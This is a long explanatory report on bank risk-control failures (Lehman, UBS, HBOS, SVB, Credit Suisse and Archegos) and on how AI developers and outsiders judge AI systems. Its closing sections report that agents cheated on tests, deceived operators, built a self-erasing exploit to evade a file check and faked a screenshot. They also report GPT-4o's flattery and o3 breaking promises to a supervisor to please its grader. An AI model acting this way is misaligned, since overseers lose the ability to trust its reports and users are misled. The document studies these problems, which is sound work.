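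Stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, are supposed to make up for this. But someone has to choose the crisis, and a severe one sounds far-fetched after a long calm. UBS considered harsher assumptions and rejected them as unrealistic. The Senior Supervisors Group reported that some firms had struggled to get their managers to pay attention to tests that assumed large price movements.

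Traders can also wear down the risk staff without overruling them. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission described daily pressure on UBS's control staff to make quick decisions that suited the business, and a tendency to keep checks as quick and minimal as possible. Lanka Business Online reported that UBS admitted its market risk staff had not challenged the CDO desk enough as subprime holdings grew. Kirkpatrick found a similar imbalance at the French bank Société Générale, where traders concentrated on expanding their business and control staff could not develop the critical scrutiny their job required.

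### Lehman Brothers and HBOS

Anton Valukas, a lawyer appointed by the bankruptcy court to investigate the collapse of Lehman Brothers, reported in March 2010 that the bank had decided in 2006 to invest much more of its own money in commercial property, takeover loans and similar assets. Lehman raised its main firm-wide limit on how much it might lose in a year from $2.3 billion for 2006 to $3.3 billion for 2007. When its positions exceeded the new limit, Lehman raised it again, first to $3.5 billion and then to $4 billion for 2008.

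Lehman's stress tests left out its property investments and private equity stakes, and for a time its takeover loans, although these were among its hardest assets to sell. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had opposed some of the larger deals. In 2007, Lehman moved her to another job and replaced her with its chief financial officer, who had little background in risk management.

This is the clearest case of managers overriding their own risk controls, but Valukas concluded that their decisions, though open to question in hindsight, were business judgements that the law allowed. Lehman set its own limits, so its managers were free to change them. A limit that managers can raise whenever they reach it shows them how much risk they are taking but does not restrain them.

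Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British mortgage lender, until the bank dismissed him in late 2004. His successor came from the sales side of the bank and had never managed risk. In 2009 Moore told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board about growing too fast and about a sales culture that was out of control. Sir James Crosby, the chief executive who had dismissed him, was by then deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, the British financial regulator, and resigned from that post the next day. HBOS said that an inquiry by KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, had found no evidence that Moore lost his job for raising concerns.

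Moore was mainly worried about how the bank sold mortgages and other products to the public, but most of the losses that ruined HBOS came from lending to companies, especially property companies. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in 2013 that the bank had to write off about £25 billion of these loans, around a fifth of the total. Moore therefore deserves less credit for predicting the collapse than he is often given.

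The Commission's findings on the risk function are stronger evidence. It found that the lending divisions held the real power, and that successive heads of group risk lacked experience in the field and knew their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. A head of risk who expects to return to one of the lending divisions has a good reason not to make enemies there. HBOS's losses were also on ordinary loans, which the bank could have examined one by one without understanding CDOs.

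### Banks that did better

Regulators in the Senior Supervisors Group surveyed eleven large banks and securities firms and met their senior managers in November 2007. Some firms had noticed the danger by the middle of 2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge their positions while doing so was still cheap. At others, senior managers did not discuss the danger until 2007, when acting on it was already becoming too difficult.

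The firms that did better passed information between departments. Some held fewer mortgage securities on the trading side because default rates were rising in their consumer lending business. These firms analyzed the loans behind a CDO themselves instead of relying on its rating. After the market turned, they sometimes sold a small part of a position to find out what it was worth. They also charged their trading desks more for using the firm's funds, and looked at the total size of positions as well as the net risk after hedging.

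The firms that did worse kept valuing super-senior slices at or near their full price while the underlying mortgages deteriorated. Managers passed bad news up the hierarchy slowly or in a distorted form. Firms tended to have more trouble where risk staff had little contact with the people running the business, although regulators did not find that the risk functions at the firms that did worse lacked independence.

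One weakness of this comparison is that the regulators sorted the firms by their results up to the end of 2007, and the Senior Supervisors Group warned in its covering letter that the turmoil was not over. Lehman had just reported a record annual profit of $4.2 billion and went bankrupt nine months later. The regulators also knew how each firm had fared when they asked about its practices, and managers at a firm with small losses will naturally describe its discussions as frank and its judgement as sound. Some findings are less open to this objection because they concern specific actions, such as whether a firm sold its mortgage securities in 2006 and whether it charged its desks for funding or gave them a flat rate.

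### Measuring the strength of a risk function

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2013, tested the link on a larger group. They collected data by hand on 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of the strength of the bank's risk function from six facts:

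- whether the bank had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole firm
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

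Principal component analysis combined the six into one number, giving more weight to those that tended to vary together. The measure of tail risk was the average daily loss on the bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about thirteen days. For the typical bank, this was 4.7%.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. An earlier version of the paper by Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with a high index in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities issued without government backing, which suggests how the risk function might have helped. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. The index had no link with share returns outside the crisis years, and one possible reason is that shareholders did not value risk control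 until they needed it.

A cautious bank might both take less risk and pay its chief risk officer well, so the officer's standing might result from the bank's caution rather than cause it. The opposite bias is also possible, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more use for a strong risk function. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher index values at banks with less capital, bigger derivatives businesses and chief executives whose pay rewarded volatility. This may be why the simple correlation between the index and tail risk was not statistically significant, and the link appeared only after they adjusted for these differences.

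To account for caution as a hidden cause, they compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any part of its culture that stays the same. They also used two statistical methods meant to separate the effect of the risk function from the effect of changes in a bank's appetite for risk. They concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but acknowledged that the two effects are very hard to tell apart.

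Another test used the Russian crisis of 1998. If banks adjusted their controls to their risks, those with the worst tail risk in 1998 should have strengthened their risk functions most. They did not, and their index stayed lower than other banks' for the next decade, which looks more like a lasting difference in culture than an adjustment to risk.

Of the two main results, the comparison during the crisis covers a real disaster, but it compares different banks, so differences in culture could explain it. Comparing each bank with itself over time rules out cultural differences that stay constant, but most of those years were calm, and the worst thirteen days of a calm year are a poor guide to a loss that has not yet happened. UBS, with its $50 billion position, would not have stood out on such a measure in 2006. It is reasonable to believe that strong risk functions helped somewhat, but one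 crisis is not enough to tell how much.

### Appointing a chief risk officer

Creating the job of chief risk officer was not enough to keep banks safe. All the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had one by 2008, compared with 40% in 1994, and the average risk management index rose over the same period. During those years, the banking system was building up the mortgage positions that nearly destroyed it.

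The Dodd-Frank Act provided a better test. It required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. Banks that made these changes only because the law required them had not chosen to become more cautious, so a fall in their risk would be good evidence that the changes worked. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, a 2019 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found no reduction in risk from either requirement. One explanation it considers is that banks may comply but treat the rules as a nuisance.

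This is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's results, because the law could require a bank to employ a chief risk officer but could not make the bank pay that person well or listen to them. A 2012 study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board, while merely having one made no clear difference. Laws and reporting lines may matter less than whatever leads a bank to take risk seriously. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) notes that the limited evidence suggests the strength of a bank's risk function stems from how the whole bank is governed.

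Chief risk officers may have encouraged banks to take more risk. In a 2017 study, the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that banks used more of the newer, riskier derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. They suggest that these officers aimed to raise returns for a given level of measured risk, and that traders felt freer to take risks once someone else was responsible for monitoring them.

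### Risk managers who saw no danger

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk staff at UBS had recognised the danger and ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken such risks just to earn bonuses. This differs from stories like Moore's, which suggest that risk staff knew and nobody listened. UBS's mortgage analysts published pessimistic research in 2007, including a presentation entitled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they did not expect AAA securities to lose value. Internal audit reviewed the investment bank many times and never warned about subprime securities.

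UBS strictly controlled the risks its staff recognised. The bank repeatedly refused requests for higher limits and for loans to finance takeovers. After losing heavily on Swiss commercial property loans in the 1990s, it came to prefer securities it could sell quickly. It therefore moved towards mortgage securities, which it thought were easy to sell.

The bank also lost money on its emergency cash reserve. *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* quotes the shareholder report, which says that the risk staff downgraded Japan in 2002, so the desk managing the reserve had to reduce its holdings of Japanese government bonds. The desk began buying American asset-backed securities instead. By June 2007 it held $30 billion of them and assumed it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. The bank later wrote off about $2 billion. Giving the risk staff more authority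 would not have helped here, since the desk was doing what they had asked.

UBS therefore needed different remedies from Lehman. Lehman's risk limits showed that its positions had grown too large, and a chief risk officer with the power to enforce them could have forced the firm to cut back. The limits at UBS measured the wrong thing, but a cap on the total size of any one type of position would have helped even if nobody knew that the slices were dangerous. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission made much the same point about the lack of a ceiling on face value.

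### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, failed in March 2023, long after the post-crisis reforms. Its deposits had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. These carried almost no risk of default, but their prices fell when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than the value recorded in its accounts, and this gap was nearly as large as its capital of $16 billion. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were about to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

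The bank had bought most of the bonds by the end of 2021, when it still had a chief risk officer, so the vacancy in that post for about eight months of 2022 does not explain those purchases. According to the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, the bank's own models had shown several times since 2017 that its exposure to interest rates was above its limits. In April 2022, the bank changed its assumption about how long depositors would leave their money there, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds it held. It also removed hedges against rising rates, because they would have reduced profits if rates fell.

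This risk was hardly hidden, unlike UBS's. The bank published the losses on its bonds in the notes to its accounts, and anyone could look up how interest rates had changed. The bank's models gave a warning, and managers changed them. Senior executives' bonuses depended on earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk.

In August 2022, Federal Reserve examiners rated Silicon Valley Bank's governance and controls as deficient but gave it passing marks for capital and liquidity. A deficient mark in any of the three meant that a bank did not count as "well managed", which restricts its ability to expand. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve relaxed this rule for large banks, which can now have one deficient mark and still count as well managed, unless that mark is the lowest possible. Supporters argued that the old rule had penalised banks with plenty of capital and cash for failings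 that did not threaten them. Michael Barr, who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, opposed the change. Under the new rule, the bank's August 2022 marks would have qualified it as well managed seven months before it failed.

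## Archegos and the prime brokers

In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion because one client, the New York investment firm Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020. The law firm Paul, Weiss conducted more than 80 interviews for the bank's directors and reported its findings in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

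### Prime brokerage and total return swaps

A prime broker is a bank or securities firm that lends hedge funds money and shares, holds their securities and settles their trades. A client with $5,000 who wants $25,000 of a company's shares can borrow the other $20,000 from the prime broker, which holds the shares as collateral. The two can instead agree to a total return swap, in which the client deposits the same $5,000, called initial margin, but never owns any shares. The prime broker promises to pay the client any rise in the shares' value above $25,000, and the client promises to pay interest and any fall below $25,000.

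The bank usually buys $25,000 of the shares itself, so its gains and losses on them offset what it owes or receives under the swap. It keeps the interest and a commission. If the client defaults, though, the bank still holds the shares, and it loses money if they fall by more than the margin before it can sell them. A prime broker is therefore much like a seller of put options.

Each day, the side that has lost money on the swap owes the other side the difference. If the shares rise to $30,000, the client can demand $5,000 in cash and use it to buy more. If the deposit is a fixed sum, it then covers 16.7% of the position instead of 20%, and the client's leverage on the swap rises from five times to six. Many brokers prevent this by recalculating the deposit every day, a practice called dynamic margining. Credit Suisse did not do this for Archegos's swaps, and in October 2020 Archegos told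 the bank that all its other prime brokers did.

### Archegos

Bill Hwang had run a hedge fund called Tiger Asia. In 2012 he and the fund settled allegations of insider trading, and the fund pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Hwang returned his outside investors' money, renamed the firm Archegos, and turned it into a family office, a company that invests one family's wealth. It started with about $500 million. A family office has no outside investors to question its decisions and is exempt from many of the reports that hedge funds must file with regulators.

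Archegos's capital grew from about $1.5 billion in April 2020 to about $16 billion in early March 2021. In December 2020 its five largest positions alone added up to 175% of its capital. It spread its trades across at least eight prime brokers, including Credit Suisse, Nomura, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Goldman Sachs. Like LTCM's lenders, each broker saw only its own trades with the client. The public saw even less, because Archegos's total return swaps were exempt from public reporting.

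### What Credit Suisse earned and what it risked

Credit Suisse earned revenue of $15.6 million from Archegos in 2018, $8.5 million in 2019 and about $16 million in 2020, and was on course to earn $40 million in 2021. Its loss on Archegos equalled about 340 years of revenue at the 2020 rate, or about 140 years at the rate expected for 2021.

In 2019, Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps to 7.5%, after Archegos told the bank that another broker charged less. Archegos had been putting up an average of 20%. At the time, its swaps were mostly bets against shares, which partly offset the shares it owned through the bank. In return for the lower margin, Archegos agreed to pay more on any position larger than two days' trading in that share. The bank never collected this surcharge, although many positions grew well past that size.

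During 2020 Archegos began using its swaps to bet on rising prices, so the swaps no longer offset its other positions. Credit Suisse left its margin requirement unchanged. By September the average margin had fallen to 5.9%, partly because the shares had risen while the deposits stayed the same.

The bank had two main measures of how much it could lose if Archegos defaulted, and both showed trouble. One, called potential exposure, had a limit of $20 million and reached $528 million in August 2020. It was calculated at a 95% confidence level, so it left out the worst 5% of outcomes. Staff distrusted it because a new model had produced some faulty figures. This was reasonable, but the model could also understate the exposure. On 5 March 2021, three weeks before the default, it put the potential exposure at about $220,000.

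The other measure was a stress test that assumed a 30% fall in share prices in developed countries. Its limit was $250 million, and in July 2020 the estimated loss reached $828 million. The head of the risk team inside the prime brokerage business asked to use a milder test, with a 20% fall. The bank's independent credit risk staff agreed, but Archegos was over the limit on that test too. Early in 2021 the credit risk staff lowered Archegos's credit rating while raising its limits to $50 million on the first measure and $500 million on the stress test.

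The bank also encouraged Archegos to bet against share indices, which improved the stress test results without reducing the main danger, a fall in only the shares Archegos held. Suppose a client has $10 billion in a few shares and a $5 billion bet against the whole market. If everything falls by 30%, the client loses $3 billion on the shares and gains $1.5 billion on the bet. If only the client's shares fall by 30%, it loses the full $3 billion. The test assumed that all shares in a region would fall by the same percentage, so it could not measure the loss in the second case.

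### Asking for more margin

Credit Suisse had a similar but smaller loss in March 2020, when the collapse of a hedge fund called Malachite cost it $214 million. It had earned less than $7 million from Malachite in six years. The bank set up a committee to compare what its riskiest clients paid with what they might cost. At its first meeting, in September 2020, the committee saw that Archegos had brought in $9.7 million so far that year and that the bank could lose $921 million on it under a stress scenario. The committee set no deadline for reducing the risk and did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021.

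In February 2021 the credit risk staff wanted another $1 billion of margin from Archegos. The head of the business's own risk team, who had previously been the salesman responsible for Archegos, objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and got $500 million, most of which Archegos already had on deposit there. The head of the risk team learned that applying the rules for Archegos's ordinary share purchases to its swaps would require another $3 billion. He had a colleague draft a proposal that would have required about $1.3 billion instead, but Archegos put off discussing it.

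On 8 March the committee decided to ask for $250 million if the talks made no progress by the middle of the following week. The bank never collected it. Instead, between 11 and 19 March it paid Archegos $2.4 billion of its swap gains. The bank owed Archegos this money, but the contract also let the bank demand more initial margin on three days' notice. Staff considered this a "nuclear" option because it might end the relationship.

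Paul, Weiss declined to speculate about how much Credit Suisse would have saved by acting earlier, but the bank's figures allow a rough estimate. On 23 March it had about $27 billion of positions with Archegos and an average margin of 9.6%, or about $2.6 billion. A margin of 20% would have given it another $2.8 billion, about half of what it lost. Archegos claimed in February to have $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin, so it might have been able to pay. If Archegos had taken its business elsewhere, Credit Suisse would have lost perhaps $40 million a year in revenue. Acting in September 2020, when the positions totalled only $9.5 billion, would have been easier.

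### The sales in March 2021

On 22 March the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, announced that it would sell $3 billion of new shares. Its share price fell 6.7% that day and kept falling. Tencent Music, another large holding, fell about 20% on 24 March. That evening Credit Suisse told Archegos to expect a demand for about $2.7 billion, and Archegos replied that it could not pay that demand or any other broker's. The next day it told its brokers that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of capital left. It asked them to wait while it sold gradually, and they refused.

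| Prime broker | Reported loss | How it sold |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion | sold about $3 billion on 26 March, then joined a coordinated sale |
| Nomura | $2.9 billion | joined the coordinated sale |
| Morgan Stanley | about $1 billion | declined the coordinated sale |
| UBS | $774 million | joined the coordinated sale |
| Goldman Sachs | immaterial | led large block sales on 26 March, declined the coordinated sale |
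| Deutsche Bank | immaterial | declined the coordinated sale |

Goldman sold shares in large blocks on Friday 26 March. Credit Suisse added $1.27 billion of the shares it held to three of these sales. It sold the rest more slowly, aiming to stay within 2% to 3% of average daily trading volume to avoid pushing prices down. Over the weekend it agreed with UBS and Nomura to coordinate their remaining sales, and it sold its next large blocks on 5 and 14 April.

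The three banks that agreed to coordinate lost about $9.2 billion between them, while the three that refused lost about $1 billion. Speed probably explains only part of the difference, since UBS coordinated and still lost less than Morgan Stanley, and the banks' positions differed in size. Margin also mattered. The head of Credit Suisse's risk team recalled Archegos saying that its other brokers charged 15% to 20% margin on swaps, which would have let them absorb a larger fall than Credit Suisse could before losing their own money. And the brokers could not all have avoided losses by selling quickly, because each large sale lowered the price for those still holding the same shares.

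Regulators concentrated on how Credit Suisse had managed its client Archegos before the default. The British bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, listed measures the bank could have taken in its *Final Notice* (2023), including raising margin, charging extra for concentrated positions and refusing to extend old swaps. It found that Credit Suisse had raised margin only when Archegos agreed, and fined the bank £87 million. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board (2023) fined it $268.5 million for failing to manage the risk "despite repeated warnings". Compliance Week reported that the Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered corrective measures. UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse in June 2023, bore these penalties. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) ended its order in May 2026.

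### Deception and warnings

Prosecutors blamed Hwang for the banks' losses. In July 2024 a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation. The jury also found Patrick Halligan, Archegos's chief financial officer, guilty of racketeering and defrauding the firm's counterparties (Morrison Foerster, 2024). A lawyer at Morrison Foerster called market manipulation "a murky area of the law" and expected both men to appeal, but doubted that they would succeed. That November, a judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison (Neumeister, 2024). Law360's *USA v. HWANG* records that in December 2025 Hwang was serving his sentence and had asked the court to cancel its order that he repay his victims. He argued that the order was tainted because the judge's clerk had accepted a job at a law firm representing Morgan Stanley.

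The conviction for manipulation also affects how to interpret Archegos's track record. Its purchases helped push up the prices of shares it already held, which increased its capital and entitled it to more cash from its brokers. Credit Suisse's staff had improved the firm's credit rating between 2012 and 2016 partly because its capital was growing. If they had relied on the growth of 2020 and 2021 in the same way, they would have been rewarding Hwang for gains that would probably disappear once he stopped buying.

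Credit Suisse's report concludes that Archegos probably deceived the bank about the full size of its positions, but also that the risks "were not hidden". Staff repeatedly pointed out that Archegos had never missed a margin call, even in the turmoil of March 2020. That record provided little evidence about what Archegos could pay if its own largest holdings collapsed together.

The bank could also have estimated the hidden total from information it already had. The papers for the committee's March meeting put Archegos's capital at about $16 billion and its leverage at up to six or seven, which implies positions of roughly $100 billion, of which Credit Suisse held $21 billion. Archegos had repeatedly said that its portfolio at the bank was typical of the whole. One position at Credit Suisse amounted to more than 8% of a company's publicly tradable shares, so Archegos as a whole might have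 controlled about 40% of those shares, or about 29% if its leverage was down to 4.7, as it had claimed in February.

Some staff understood the danger. In February an analyst warned the head of the business's risk team that if one of the large holdings got into trouble, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously". The team's head later said he had not focused on that part of the message, and neither he nor the credit risk staff raised the point at the March meeting. The Federal Reserve also found, in an order quoted in Investment Executive's *UBS sanctioned for Credit Suisse’s Archegos failures*, that staff had repeatedly raised red flags with several levels of management.

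Deception can explain why brokers underestimated Archegos's total positions, but not why Credit Suisse charged so little, ignored its own limits and left its contractual rights unused. A lender's carelessness does not excuse lying to it. Still, other brokers dealt with the same client and lost far less, which suggests that Credit Suisse's own decisions account for much of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because Archegos may not have told every broker the same things.

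### What disclosure could have shown

A lender to a firm like Archegos most needs to know the client's total position in each company and how long it would take to sell. Credit Suisse's five largest positions included some equal to three to seven days of all trading in the shares. If a seller could account for a tenth of each day's trading without moving the price much, a position equal to five days' trading would take 50 trading days to sell. If the client held five times as much across all its brokers, selling everything would take about a year. In January 2021 Archegos estimated it could sell its whole portfolio in two weeks to a month.

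Credit Suisse could have demanded more information by contract, but it gave up some of what it was entitled to. When it moved Archegos's swaps to another of its British companies in December 2020, it agreed that Archegos had to disclose a stake only if it exceeded 20% of a company. The Prudential Regulation Authority says the previous threshold was 5%, while Paul, Weiss says the old contract already set it at 20% and the standard term by then was 10%.

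Public rules have changed less than one might expect after such large losses. In December 2021 the SEC proposed that investors report large swap positions publicly. Archegos's stake in ViacomCBS, worth $5.1 billion at Credit Suisse alone, would surely have been large enough to require a report. The SEC adopted a rule against fraud and manipulation in such swaps in 2023, but withdrew the reporting proposal in June 2025.

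Investors who had held the same shares as Archegos also sued Morgan Stanley and Goldman, accusing them of selling on inside information. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025) describes judges who were uneasy about how quietly Archegos had used swaps to build its positions but noted that the SEC allowed this. The judges ruled for the banks that September, partly because brokers dealing at arm's length owed Archegos no special duty of loyalty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025).

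*Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that American rules already required swap dealers to file quarterly risk reports with regulators, after review by the unit's board or chief executive, and that the Paul, Weiss report does not mention them. Public reporting of the total would have helped other brokers and anyone thinking of buying ViacomCBS shares. It might have made less difference at Credit Suisse, where staff approved every payment in the $2.4 billion while Archegos was still putting off their request for more margin.

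## AI developers judged by benchmark scores and revenue

Most people who judge AI developers have no rights like those in Credit Suisse's contract with Archegos, which let the bank demand information and more margin. Investors decide how much to invest, customers choose which model to buy, governments decide what to regulate, and the public decides whether to trust the companies. They rely heavily on benchmark scores, revenue, user numbers and the absence of a catastrophe so far.

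A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some testing firms combine several benchmarks into an index that ranks models by a single number, much as the Sharpe ratio ranks funds.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. He also puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July of that year.

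The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best agent a year earlier scored 2.5%, so progress was fast, but an investor who had seen only the mathematics score would probably overestimate how much paid work these systems could do.

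Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, because customers spend their own money and can stop. But they pay for how useful a model is to them, so they have little reason to pay extra for careful training unless it affects their own work.

Outsiders see little of how developers train their models, what unreleased models they have, or how their own staff use AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got a rare look at all this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

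Outsiders depend largely on what a developer decides to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) credited Anthropic with revealing some alarming facts in August 2026 that it did not have to disclose. He assumed that the company had not silently left out the worst facts.

### Developers judging their own AI systems

AI developers also rely on agents whose work they cannot fully follow. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its production software. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes Google as saying it uses AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code".

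Nobody is likely to read all of that code closely, so developers depend on automated tests. Passing those tests is weaker evidence of good code than it seems. When METR (2025) gave an agent a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. In 2026 METR found that agents could complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, which is also harder to score.

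A developer can examine its agents far more closely than a pension fund's trustees can examine an investment manager. It can run the same system a thousand times, change its instructions, and read its written reasoning. But this access helps only if the developer uses it. According to Secure AI Now, agents often have permissions comparable to a human employee's, and METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee what the agents did.

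A developer that misjudges its own systems also misinforms the outsiders who judge it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. It adds that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

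### How scores rise without better models

A developer can raise its score by submitting many models and publishing the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4.

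This has the same effect as choosing the best of many unskilled funds. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The website's operators replied that letting one developer submit more versions than another was not unfair. That may be so, but readers still need to know how many versions a developer tried.

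Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this by writing new problems that matched a popular benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The most advanced models showed little or no drop, so memorisation did not explain why they led the rankings.

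A newer problem is that agents can cheat during the test itself. Secure AI Now reports METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its figure as a minimum. If an agent appears to succeed in 50 of 100 attempts but cheated in 16% of those successes, its real score is 42, which evaluators can find only by checking how the agent got its results.

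METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their operators, or both. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, to avoid a check for altered files. Another faked a screenshot of a web page. Agents routinely did such things on hard tasks, either to complete them or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

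### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it much too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

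Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems, but its release process included no test for flattery. The company had to choose between the good test results and a few testers' impressions, and it released the update. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

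The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. The trial could show that this training had worked, but users who enjoyed the flattery would not report it as a fault.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It could respond quickly because the fault affected ordinary conversations among a very large number of users. A fault that did serious harm in one conversation in ten million, or only after months of use, could have passed the same tests and gone unnoticed that weekend.

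The company has since committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when the user numbers look good. This will sometimes be difficult because, as with a bank risk manager's objections, people can easily see what is lost when a tester stops a popular update but can't see the harm this prevents.

### Learning to please the grader

Training on the thumbs-up signal is one form of reinforcement learning. A model tries many tasks, a grader (often an automatic program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Models of either kind behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

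*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its grader by changing what it believes about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader liked one coding style and users liked another, and the second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will use different styles. Reading a lot about coding styles should affect both copies in the same way, so it should not produce this difference.

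They could have stated the grader's preference in each task's instructions, but a capable model might have recognised that as a test and behaved accordingly.

The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less between versions. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

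In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The models broke their promises at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
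|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who tested only the late version that believed honesty was in its interest would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have called it trustworthy.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that other researchers had trained to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the study, reports that the gap in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of one model and 86 for the version trained to cheat. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

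The o3 result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably went through far less reinforcement learning than o3, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. The o3 versions were also not the product OpenAI sold, which had gone through safety training.

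The effect can be expected in some models because training reinforces behavior that tends to accompany success, even if nobody intends this or rewards the behavior directly. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task involve guessing what the grader wants, and the grader rewards 60% of those attempts and 40% of the others. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its rewards, the guessing attempts will rise from 50% to 60% of all attempts after one round (0.30 out of 0.50) and to about 69% after two.

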